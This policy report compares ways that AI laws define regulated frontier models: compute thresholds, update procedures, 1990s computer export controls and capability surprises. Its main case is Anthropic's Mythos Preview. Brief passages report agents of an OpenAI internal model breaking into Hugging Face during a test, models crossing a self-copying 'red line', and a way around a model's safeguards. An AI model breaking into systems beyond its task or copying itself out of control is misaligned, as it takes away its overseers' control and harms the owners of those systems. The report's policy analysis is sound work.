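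The EU's drafters may have borrowed the British wording, but they left out "today's". In a statute, that word could have fixed the comparison at October 2023, so that any model as good as GPT-4 would have met the definition indefinitely. Without it, the standard rises whenever a better model appears. Neither the British nor the EU definition kept the 2023 paper's condition that the model could be dangerous.

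### How many models each kind of threshold catches

A threshold in training compute can also be relative. Every three months, a regulator could identify the largest model trained so far and require extra reporting on any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning compared this approach with fixed thresholds in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published in April 2025. These are their median projections:

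| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of the year | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of the year | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The first two rows are running totals, and the last is a yearly count. The 10²⁵ threshold covers about 22 new models in 2025 and 48 in 2028, while the relative threshold covers around 15 each year.

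The forecast number of models close in size to the largest stays fairly steady, largely because of how Kumar and Manning calculate it. They forecast how much computing companies will use for AI, with growth of about fourfold a year, and assign 30% to 40% of it to training models for release. They divide that training compute among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of training compute. In their simulations, the largest model uses between 5% and 50%. Because these are all shares, the number of models near the top stays about the same however fast the total grows.

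The actual counts for 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11. They show no upward trend, but the number more than doubled from 2020 to 2021, and the 90% range for 2028 runs from 7 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing more easily around a relative threshold than a fixed one, though not very precisely.

The count also depends on how long the duties last. If they end once a model falls more than a factor of ten behind, the regulator's list is always short. If they last as long as people use the model, the medians add up to about 60 models over the four years.

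### The trouble with comparing models

The main weakness of a relative threshold is that a model does not become safer when others overtake it. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier.

A relative compute threshold rises as the largest training runs grow, but the threshold needed to catch a given dangerous ability falls as algorithms improve. Suppose that both start at 10²⁵ FLOP and the largest training run grows fourfold a year. After two years the relative threshold has risen 16-fold, to 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute needed for the ability falls threefold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the threshold needed to catch it has fallen to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than a hundred times lower.

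How a model compares with the newest ones matters in some ways. The newest models deserve the most testing because nobody has had much time to learn what they can do. An older model may also become less dangerous as defences improve, and Anderljung and colleagues give this as one reason the category of frontier models should change over time.

A relative definition therefore seems suitable for deciding which new models need close examination, but not for deciding when a developer may drop its safeguards. A law could use it to decide when a developer's duties begin, and require evidence about how dangerous the model is before those duties end.

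Anderljung and colleagues also suggest comparing new models with the most capable model that has proved safe, instead of the most capable model of any kind. If thorough tests showed that a model lacked dangerous abilities, the regulator would exempt every model likely to be weaker. The boundary would rise only as tests showed more capable models to be safe. But it is hard to know beforehand which models will be weaker. A new model may use less compute than the safe one but have better data or a more efficient algorithm, and its developer may not want to reveal either.

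Another option in the paper is a compute threshold that falls by formula as new models do better on standard tests. The threshold would at least move in the right direction, but whoever runs the formula would need a supply of tests that stay informative. The paper doesn't recommend any of these options or call any of them fully satisfying. Sara Hooker, who strongly criticised compute thresholds in 2024, was listed as a contributor, though being listed did not imply agreement with every claim.

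### Who can change the number

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't need a new vote on the whole law. The Commission consults experts from the member states and then adopts the change. Under Article 97, the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. The Council needs a qualified majority to object, so two large countries cannot block a change by themselves.

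The article gives two examples of relevant developments, better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because models now need less compute to reach the same ability. More efficient hardware could be a reason to raise it, because it makes computing cheaper and more developers can afford to cross the threshold. The Act doesn't state which reason should prevail.

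California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department cannot change the definitions itself. The legislature would have to pass a bill, which the governor could veto. New York and Illinois copied California's definition, but each would have to pass its own bill to adopt any amendment, so the three laws could easily diverge.

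The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to put the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in charge of the federal definition. After consulting companies, the agency would write a definition based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk and update it regularly. The FRONTIER Act, still a bill, would let officials adjust a compute threshold by rule. Officials have more freedom under the voluntary scheme in which the National Security Agency designates models for their cyber capabilities, because they can change the test without publishing it.

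| | Who decides | How fast | Who can block a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission | No deadline to act, then three to six months for objections | Parliament or the Council |
| California, SB 53 | The legislature, after a yearly recommendation | As long as a bill takes | Either house, or the governor by veto |
| Center for Data Innovation's proposal | A federal agency | Regular updates, with no interval specified | Not specified |

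On paper, the EU AI Act has the quickest updating procedure of any frontier AI statute now in force, but the Commission has not yet used it to change the compute threshold.

### The EU review that has not produced a number

By July 2025, many people already considered the threshold for "systemic" AI models out of date. France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it. The Commission planned to brief member states that September and wanted to keep the update separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law.

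In February 2026 the review was on the Commission's list of priorities for the year. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note that put procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models at the top and moved the criteria for systemic risk to a list of less urgent work. This order is questionable because better criteria would help the Commission designate dangerous models that fall below any compute threshold.

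By 9 April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to cross 10²⁵ FLOP in the following months. In late August, the Center for Data Innovation still gave 10²⁵ as the EU's threshold. There is no sign that the Commission has adopted a delegated act since then, so as of December 2026 developers should assume that the original threshold applies.

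One possible explanation for the delay is that updating the threshold requires deciding what it is for. It is now much too low to identify only the few most advanced models, but too high to identify models with the abilities that worried legislators in 2023. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023 takes about 3.7 × 10²³ today.

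National interest complicates the decision, because a threshold of 10²⁶ would exclude France's Mistral Large 2. The French position may still be right, since a model from 2024 is no longer among the most advanced. But helping local companies is a different aim from measuring risk, and a higher threshold would also exclude foreign models of the same size.

### Export controls on fast computers

The United States tried something similar in the 1990s, when it required a licence to export computers above a certain speed because foreign governments could use them to design nuclear weapons or break codes. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

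The threshold soon needed raising. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, give the history. These were the main steps for countries such as China and Russia:

| Year | Licence required above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for anyone |
| 1999 | 6,500 for military users, 12,300 for civilian ones |
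| 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The speed threshold that defined a high-performance computer rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, equivalent to doubling every year. By 2004 a new desktop computer could perform 6,000 to 12,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), at least thirty times the 1992 threshold.

Congress slowed the process with a 1997 law that made exporters notify the government before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a country of concern. The president could raise that level only by sending Congress a written justification and waiting six months. One increase, to 12,500 MTOPS, took effect on 14 August 2000. Sixteen days later, President Clinton told Congress he wanted to raise the level again. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

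In January 2001 Clinton said he would support ending the controls because there was no meaningful standard to base them on, but the law required him to keep them. The House of Representatives rejected a repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207.

The export regulations also contained a separate figure of 500 MTOPS, which helped determine which licence applications needed an additional review. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that this figure had been "repeatedly overlooked" as officials raised the main threshold.

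### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised both the measure and the reasons for each increase. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) concluded that the controls were ineffective because buyers could link many slower computers that needed no licence. Such clusters had already reached 70,000 MTOPS, when the threshold for one machine was 28,000. GAO, relying on government and industry experts, called MTOPS an "outdated and invalid" way to decide which computers needed a licence.

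The president's justifications were supposed to cover all military uses of the newly freed computers and their effect on national security. GAO found that they covered only selected uses, did not explain how any of them would affect security, and concentrated on which computers foreign buyers could already get. The evidence of foreign availability was sometimes weak too. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) had found that the 1996 relaxation relied on a Stanford study that lacked evidence for its claim that fast computers were too widely available to control.

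The computer industry argued that the controls gave business to foreign competitors. But American manufacturers reported losing no sales to foreign competitors in the countries of concern, according to testimony in GAO's *Export Controls*, which summarises another 1998 report. The amounts at stake also seem to have been modest. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that licence applications for computer equipment, technology and software for China totalled $35 million in the 2004 financial year, when the United States exported $24 billion of computers and components worldwide.

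Replacing the measure took even longer than raising the threshold. The Stanford study had called MTOPS a poor benchmark in 1995. In 2000 GAO recommended that a panel of experts look at alternatives, and the Commerce Department convened one in 2004. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of 40 countries that coordinates such controls, agreed on a new formula in December 2005, and the United States adopted it in April 2006.

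The new formula counts only high-precision arithmetic and multiplies a computer's peak speed by a weight. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, specialised chips that apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for other processors. Computers rated above 0.75 "weighted teraflops", or trillions of weighted operations per second, needed a licence. A vector machine reached that threshold at a peak of about 0.83 trillion operations a second, and an ordinary cluster at 2.5 trillion. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the old formula had treated cheap, widely available systems too much like the specialised machines that mattered most for security.

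This was a better measure, but the threshold was still hard to check. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that officials could not document how they had arrived at 0.75. Since 2002 the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers under extensive conditions, and 28 of them would no longer need a licence at that threshold. The Defense Department replied that computing changed too fast for a complete analysis of military uses to be practical.

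The replacement went out of date too. The Wassenaar countries agreed to raise the new threshold in December 2009, but the president's report did not reach Congress until February 2011, according to a rule quoted in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

### What carries over to AI

Both thresholds count operations, and people can get around them by combining or improving computers or models that fall below them. Computer buyers did this by linking machines into clusters. AI developers can do it by training a small model on a larger one's answers or by letting the model reason for longer. In both cases the measure itself needs reviewing, because a more accurate number helps little once the measure no longer tracks the danger.

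Current compute thresholds could be overlooked in the same way as the forgotten 500 MTOPS figure. They now appear in the AI Act, the Commission's guidelines and three state laws, and the guidelines derive further limits from them, such as the one-third rule for modified models. If the Commission changes the 10²⁵ threshold, it will have to find and check every number that depends on it.

The argument from availability applies less well to safety duties than to export controls. Export officials had good reason to consider availability, because refusing to sell China a computer achieves little if China can buy the same machine elsewhere. But if ten companies have models that can help make a weapon, safeguards on each of them still matter, because an attacker needs only one model without safeguards. That changes if anyone can download an equally capable model. Even then, the spread of a dangerous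 ability does not make it harmless, and is a reason for other protective measures.

Computers kept getting faster, and officials argued only about how far to raise the MTOPS threshold. With AI, the largest training runs are growing, but the compute needed for a given ability is falling. If officials raise a compute threshold every year or two, as they did with MTOPS, they will let through more and more models with the abilities the law was meant to catch.

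An exporter could calculate a computer's MTOPS from its design, whereas calculating a model's training compute depends on records that the developer keeps. The computer was also a physical object that had to cross a border, while a model can cross one as a file.

### Adaptability, certainty and pressure

Developers need to know the rules before they commit months of computing to a model. If the threshold falls during training, a developer can take on duties it didn't plan for. The EU's objection period gives at least three months' warning, which is about as long as one large training run takes. A relative threshold can make planning harder, because a developer's status depends on how much compute its competitors use, which they often keep secret. The regulator could solve much of this by publishing a reference figure at fixed intervals and applying it only to training that starts afterwards.

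If officials can easily change a threshold, companies can lobby them to change it. A company that would escape regulation under a higher threshold knows what it would gain, while the people a lower threshold would protect are unlikely to follow the debate. Regulators also depend on the companies for technical knowledge. The Center for Data Innovation wants the federal agency to consult the private sector, which is reasonable but gives the largest developers a regular opportunity to argue for a definition that suits them.

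Anderljung and colleagues describe the danger of "regulatory creep", in which officials keep widening what they count as a dangerous capability until the rules overburden developers. They suggest that the legislature list the factors officials must consider, such as the scale and probability of the harm, though they expect such estimates to be difficult and contentious.

In the EU, Parliament and the Council can each veto a change to the threshold. This protects against sudden changes in either direction, but there is nothing to veto if the Commission doesn't act. California sets a yearly deadline for advice, but the legislature is free to ignore that advice. A better system would combine the two by requiring the Commission, or a similar body, to decide by a fixed date each year whether to raise, lower or keep the threshold, and to publish its reasons.

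However, a duty to publish reasons needs some enforcement. American presidents had to justify each new MTOPS threshold, and GAO repeatedly found the justifications inadequate, but the thresholds went up anyway. In 2002 GAO suggested that Congress consider making the government comply fully with the law before changing the threshold again. The government still raised the threshold in 2006 with a report that did not meet the requirements.

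## How each kind of definition copes with capability surprises

Anyone who drafts an AI law has to guess where dangerous abilities will appear. A capability surprise is an ability that turns up sooner, more cheaply or in a different kind of model than the drafters guessed. It can take three forms:

- A leading model gains an ability early. Its developer is rich and well known, and usually notices before anyone else, so the main problem is getting the developer to tell the government.
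- A known ability becomes cheap. Officials already know what to worry about, but companies they have never dealt with can now produce it, as DeepSeek did with R1.
- A danger appears in a model that the law doesn't cover, such as a specialised biological model or one that a company uses only internally.

If researchers could predict abilities well, legislators could adjust a definition before each surprise, and the choice of definition would matter much less.

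### How well anyone can predict abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small language models lack and larger ones have. On some tasks, including three-digit addition, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, and then scores rose sharply. This worried people in AI policy because a slightly larger model might gain a dangerous skill that tests on smaller models gave no sign of.

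Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits, the test gives credit only if all ten are right, and the model is equally likely to get each digit right:

| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
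| 99% | 90% |

A researcher who counts correct digits sees steady improvement. One who counts correct answers sees almost nothing and then a steep rise.

Partial scores can therefore give some warning. But a regulator often cares most about the all-or-nothing score, because an attacker who completes nine steps out of ten hasn't broken in. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute, describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, averaged 22 steps, only about a third more, but finished in three of its ten attempts.

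New models can soon outpace even a sound estimate of past progress. Britain's AI Security Institute measures the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length had been doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year. Leaving out any single model changed the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it described past progress well. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin.

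Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

General ability has also risen faster than its earlier trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and its top score had been rising by about 14 points a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, beating the previous record by five points, a gain that would take about four months at the earlier rate. Later that month, it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the new record.

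A seven-month error is tolerable if a legislature only wants to know whether its definition will need revising next year, but it is serious for a government that has to warn hospitals and banks before a model comes out. A general index also doesn't show which skill will become dangerous. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the AI Security Institute thinks hacking ability increasingly arises as a by-product of better programming and autonomy.

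The tests are also running out of difficult tasks. METR measures the length of the software tasks that an AI agent can complete half the time. Bello reports that METR estimated this length at about 17 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. In many cases the model could also write a working exploit, code that uses a flaw to attack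 a system.

Anthropic called Mythos Preview a general-purpose model. It had not built the model specifically for hacking, and it attributed the hacking to the model's skill at coding and reasoning.

Outside tests mostly support the company's account. The model solved 73% of the AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking challenges, and no model could complete any of these before April 2025. But the institute's simulated networks had no active defenders, so it could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended network. Epoch AI found a clear leap in writing exploits. Its evidence of a leap in finding flaws was weaker, because companies were also spending much more on the search. For the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

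Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access, for cybersecurity work only, to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. By June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

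Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the decision to withhold the model did not come from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its capability thresholds. Under that policy, the card assesses risks from known and new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models, and the automation of research, but not from hacking. Anthropic had one of the most detailed frameworks in the industry, yet it had to improvise when the danger came from hacking.

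#### Which laws applied

California's SB 53 probably covered Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic tested the model under the compliance framework it had written for that law, which suggests the company thought the law applied, though an outsider would need to know the training compute to be sure. But SB 53 doesn't prohibit releasing a dangerous model, and its maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The law firm CMS concludes in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that the decision to release was largely the company's own.

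SB 53 also covers internal use, which began on 24 February for Mythos Preview. Large developers must send the state summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). On a quarterly schedule, the first summary to mention Mythos Preview could have arrived as late as May, more than a month after the public announcement.

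CMS had little doubt that the model would count as a general-purpose model with systemic risk under EU law, but some doubt that the EU had any authority over a model that was not on its market. Farrell (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that the duties begin as early as pre-training if the developer plans to sell the model in the EU. Even so, the Commission could not impose fines until August, and the AI Act doesn't require approval before such a model goes on sale, although it does require a check before a hiring tool is sold.

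#### How governments responded

Britain's AI Security Institute published its test results within six days of the announcement, and two days later ministers wrote to business leaders about the risk. Farrell points out that Britain had more expertise than the EU but, unlike the EU, no legal power to compel anything. In late May, Commission officials were still preparing to visit San Francisco to ask for information and access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the EU's cybersecurity agency still had no effective access (MLex, 2026).

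In Washington, the treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve summoned bank chiefs to an urgent meeting on the day of the announcement (Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026)). The model then dominated the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said she didn't think there was a governance framework for such things (The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026)). In June, President Trump signed the executive order on cyber capabilities.

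Ten days later, on 12 June, the US government went much further. Anthropic had just released two versions of a successor: Fable 5, for the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed. The Commerce Department told the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The reported reason was a way around the safeguards, which Anthropic described as a narrow problem. Officials lifted the controls at the end of June, and the company restored global access to Fable 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

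The government never published a standard for the decision. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two it might have used. One would control only models that give an adversary something other available models don't, which would be rare. The other would control any model with a sensitive ability, which might include nearly every frontier model. The narrower standard is harder to apply because officials must know what every other model can do, so they may drift towards the broader one.

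Anthropic's restraint also had a limited effect, because other companies were close behind. On 30 April Willison (2026) noted that GPT-5.5, which the AI Security Institute had found comparable to Mythos Preview, was already generally available. Epoch AI explains that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that the version Anthropic gave its partners was much better at writing exploits. That later version finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, up from three, and completed a second simulation that no model had solved before. A test result therefore applies to only one version of a model, and officials who have tested an early version may be reassured too soon.

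Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argue in *The Next Mythos Moments* that this was in some ways an easy case. Software companies could use the model to repair their products before attackers had anything similar, and a few weeks' lead might have been enough. Vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take far longer to prepare. They also worry that a company that finds a dangerous biological ability in its model might keep quiet about it, having seen what happened to Anthropic.

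### Six definitions and six models

The table shows whether each kind of definition, had it been in force before the model existed, would have covered the model before the danger arose. The compute line is the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP, and the relative line is a tenth of the largest known training run. The capability test is a pre-release government test for hacking and biological weapons skills. The company-based rule covers developers that spend heavily on AI research. "D" marks answers documented in legal texts, test results or published figures, and "I" marks inferences.

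| | Intended use | Description of generality | Fixed compute line | Relative line | Capability test | Company-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (2022) | No (D) | Yes (I) | No (I) | Yes (I) | No (I) | Unclear (I) |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | No (I) | Yes (I) | No (D) | No, narrowly (I) | Unclear (I) | Unclear (I) |
| Mythos Preview (2026) | No (I) | Yes (D) | Probably (I) | Probably (I) | Yes (D) | Yes (I) |
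| Evo 2, a biological model (2025) | No (I) | Probably not (I) | No (D) | No (I) | Not as released (D) | No (I) |
| A small distilled model, 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No (I) | Yes (I) | No (I) | No (I) | Yes, if someone tests it (I) | Only if a large company made it (I) |
| OpenAI's internal research model (2026) | No (I) | Disputed (D) | Unknown (I) | Unknown (I) | Too late (D) | Yes (I) |
| **Harmless models also covered** | Few models, but many products (I) | Hundreds (D) | Dozens, and rising (D) | Most of about 15 a year (I) | Few, if the test is accurate (I) | Nearly all those of a few companies (I) |

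Intended use fails in every row because these models either had no declared purpose or had one, such as biological research, that is not on a high-risk list. It can still work as a test for hiring tools and credit scores, because their harm comes from how they are used.

A definition that describes generality covers the most models in time, but it also covers hundreds of harmless ones, so a legislature can attach only light duties to it. It misses Evo 2 as well, and it may also miss the internal model if its drafters limit it to models on the market.

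The relative line came very close to covering R1. At a tenth of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B, it would have been 3.8 × 10²⁴, and DeepSeek used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for R1's base model. A month later xAI released Grok-3, which would have raised the line to 4.6 × 10²⁵. A relative line therefore rises further above models trained with little compute just as they are becoming more capable. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) had already warned that nearly every major AI regulation depended on the assumption that larger pre-training runs were the main source of new abilities.

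The capability test best separates dangerous models from harmless ones, but its results are the least certain. In Bello's example, researchers at Fudan University found that Meta's and Alibaba's models had crossed a "red line" for copying themselves, while Shanghai AI Laboratory tested the same models and found that none had. Testing before release was also too late for OpenAI's internal model, whose agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

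Only the company-based rule clearly covers that internal model, but it does little about Evo 2 or a cheap copy by an unknown developer.

### A low compute line followed by tests

Because the definitions fail on different models, a legislature can combine them. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, shares Heim and Koessler's view of compute as a first filter. One way to build such a law would be:

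1. A developer notifies a public body of any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, whatever the model produces.
2. The body runs a short screening test for hacking, biological and other known dangers.
3. Models that do well on the screen get a full test, with good tools and plenty of time.
4. Only models that reach a set level in the full test have serious duties, such as protecting their parameters from theft.

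Suppose, for illustration, that 200 models are above the line and five of them are dangerous. If the tests identify 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of the others, they would flag four or five dangerous models and about ten harmless ones. Roughly two-thirds of the developers with serious duties would have them unnecessarily, but there would be about 14 such developers instead of 200.

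This design would require testing of R1, Evo 2 and the distilled model, since all three used between 2 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also require testing of Mythos Preview, whether or not its developer chose to tell anyone. If the duty to notify began before internal use, it would also cover the internal model, although the tests would need secure conditions.

Several failures remain. The smallest ESM3 protein model and the drug-discovery model that generated designs for nerve agents are probably far below 10²⁴ FLOP. Evo 2 would pass as released, although someone could later train it on the missing virus data using little compute. The tests would also miss any danger that nobody had thought to test for, as Anthropic's thresholds missed hacking.

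The line would also go out of date. If algorithms improve at the rate that is Epoch AI's best guess, another developer could match the distilled model within a year while staying below the line, so officials would have to keep lowering it. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) told California that updating is perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, because without it a law may soon stop covering its targets.

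### Company duties and a power to designate

Another combination starts with the spending trigger from Ball and Ramakrishnan's 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper. Companies that spend more than the trigger amount would have to secure their models, contain their tests, assess internal use and report unexpected dangerous abilities within days. A public body could also designate any other model, general or specialised, after testing it.

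Under this law, Anthropic would have had to report Mythos Preview's hacking ability soon after finding it, rather than waiting for a quarterly summary, and the government would have depended less on the company's goodwill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *After Mythos* argues that little in existing rules would reliably compel the next developer to show restraint similar to Anthropic's. The law would also have required OpenAI to contain its tests in July, whatever the model's origin and whether or not it was on the market.

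This design is weakest outside the large companies, because the public body could designate Evo 2 or a distilled model only after learning that it existed. If the developer had already published the parameters, designation would come too late to recall them. The design copes best with abilities that appear early in leading models and with companies' internal use of their models. The compute line with tests copes better with abilities that need little compute. A legislature could adopt both if it had the staff to enforce them.

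Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, propose a much stricter combination to slow AI development. In one option, auditors inside the companies would check that, for example, at least 70% of computing goes to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research that the company publishes, leaving at most 5% for everything else. The government would measure the models' abilities and adjust the percentages. The rule covers all of a company's computing, so a company could not avoid it by keeping a model internal. They concede that their compute and capability rules are imperfect proxies for risk, and would eventually prefer a limit on risk itself, as estimated by independent assessors. They also admit that such estimates are subjective, which makes them easier for a government to abuse.

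### When light duties become a burden

Both combinations work only if the first duty imposes little burden. A notification form looks trivial for Google, but a university laboratory may need a lawyer to find out whether it has to file one. Developers also release new versions often, and Mythos Preview improved so much between versions that a regulator would want to retest each significant update. If each of the 200 models in the earlier example had four such updates a year, the public body would have to run 800 screens, and developers who needed a result before release might have to wait.

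Light duties can also become heavier. After Mythos Preview, the director of the White House National Economic Council suggested that developers should have to prove their models safe before release, as drug companies do. Leicht and Phillips-Robins fear that licensing with unknown standards would stifle innovation without reliably making anyone safer, and that approval might depend on a company's relations with the government. A register of 200 models would make it easier to introduce licensing in a hurry. In April, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that regulating too early may miss the target and distort the technology, while regulating too late may let it get out of control, according to a Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times.

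These are good reasons to limit the first stage, but not to drop it. Exempting small developers would remove most of the paperwork, but also most of the protection against cheap and specialised models. It would be better for the public body to pay for the screening, accept one short form for all its purposes, and let a release go ahead if the body hasn't responded within a fixed number of days. With that deadline, however, an understaffed office would let some dangerous models through unexamined. The legislature would have to fund enough testers to keep up, and more each time officials lowered the compute threshold.
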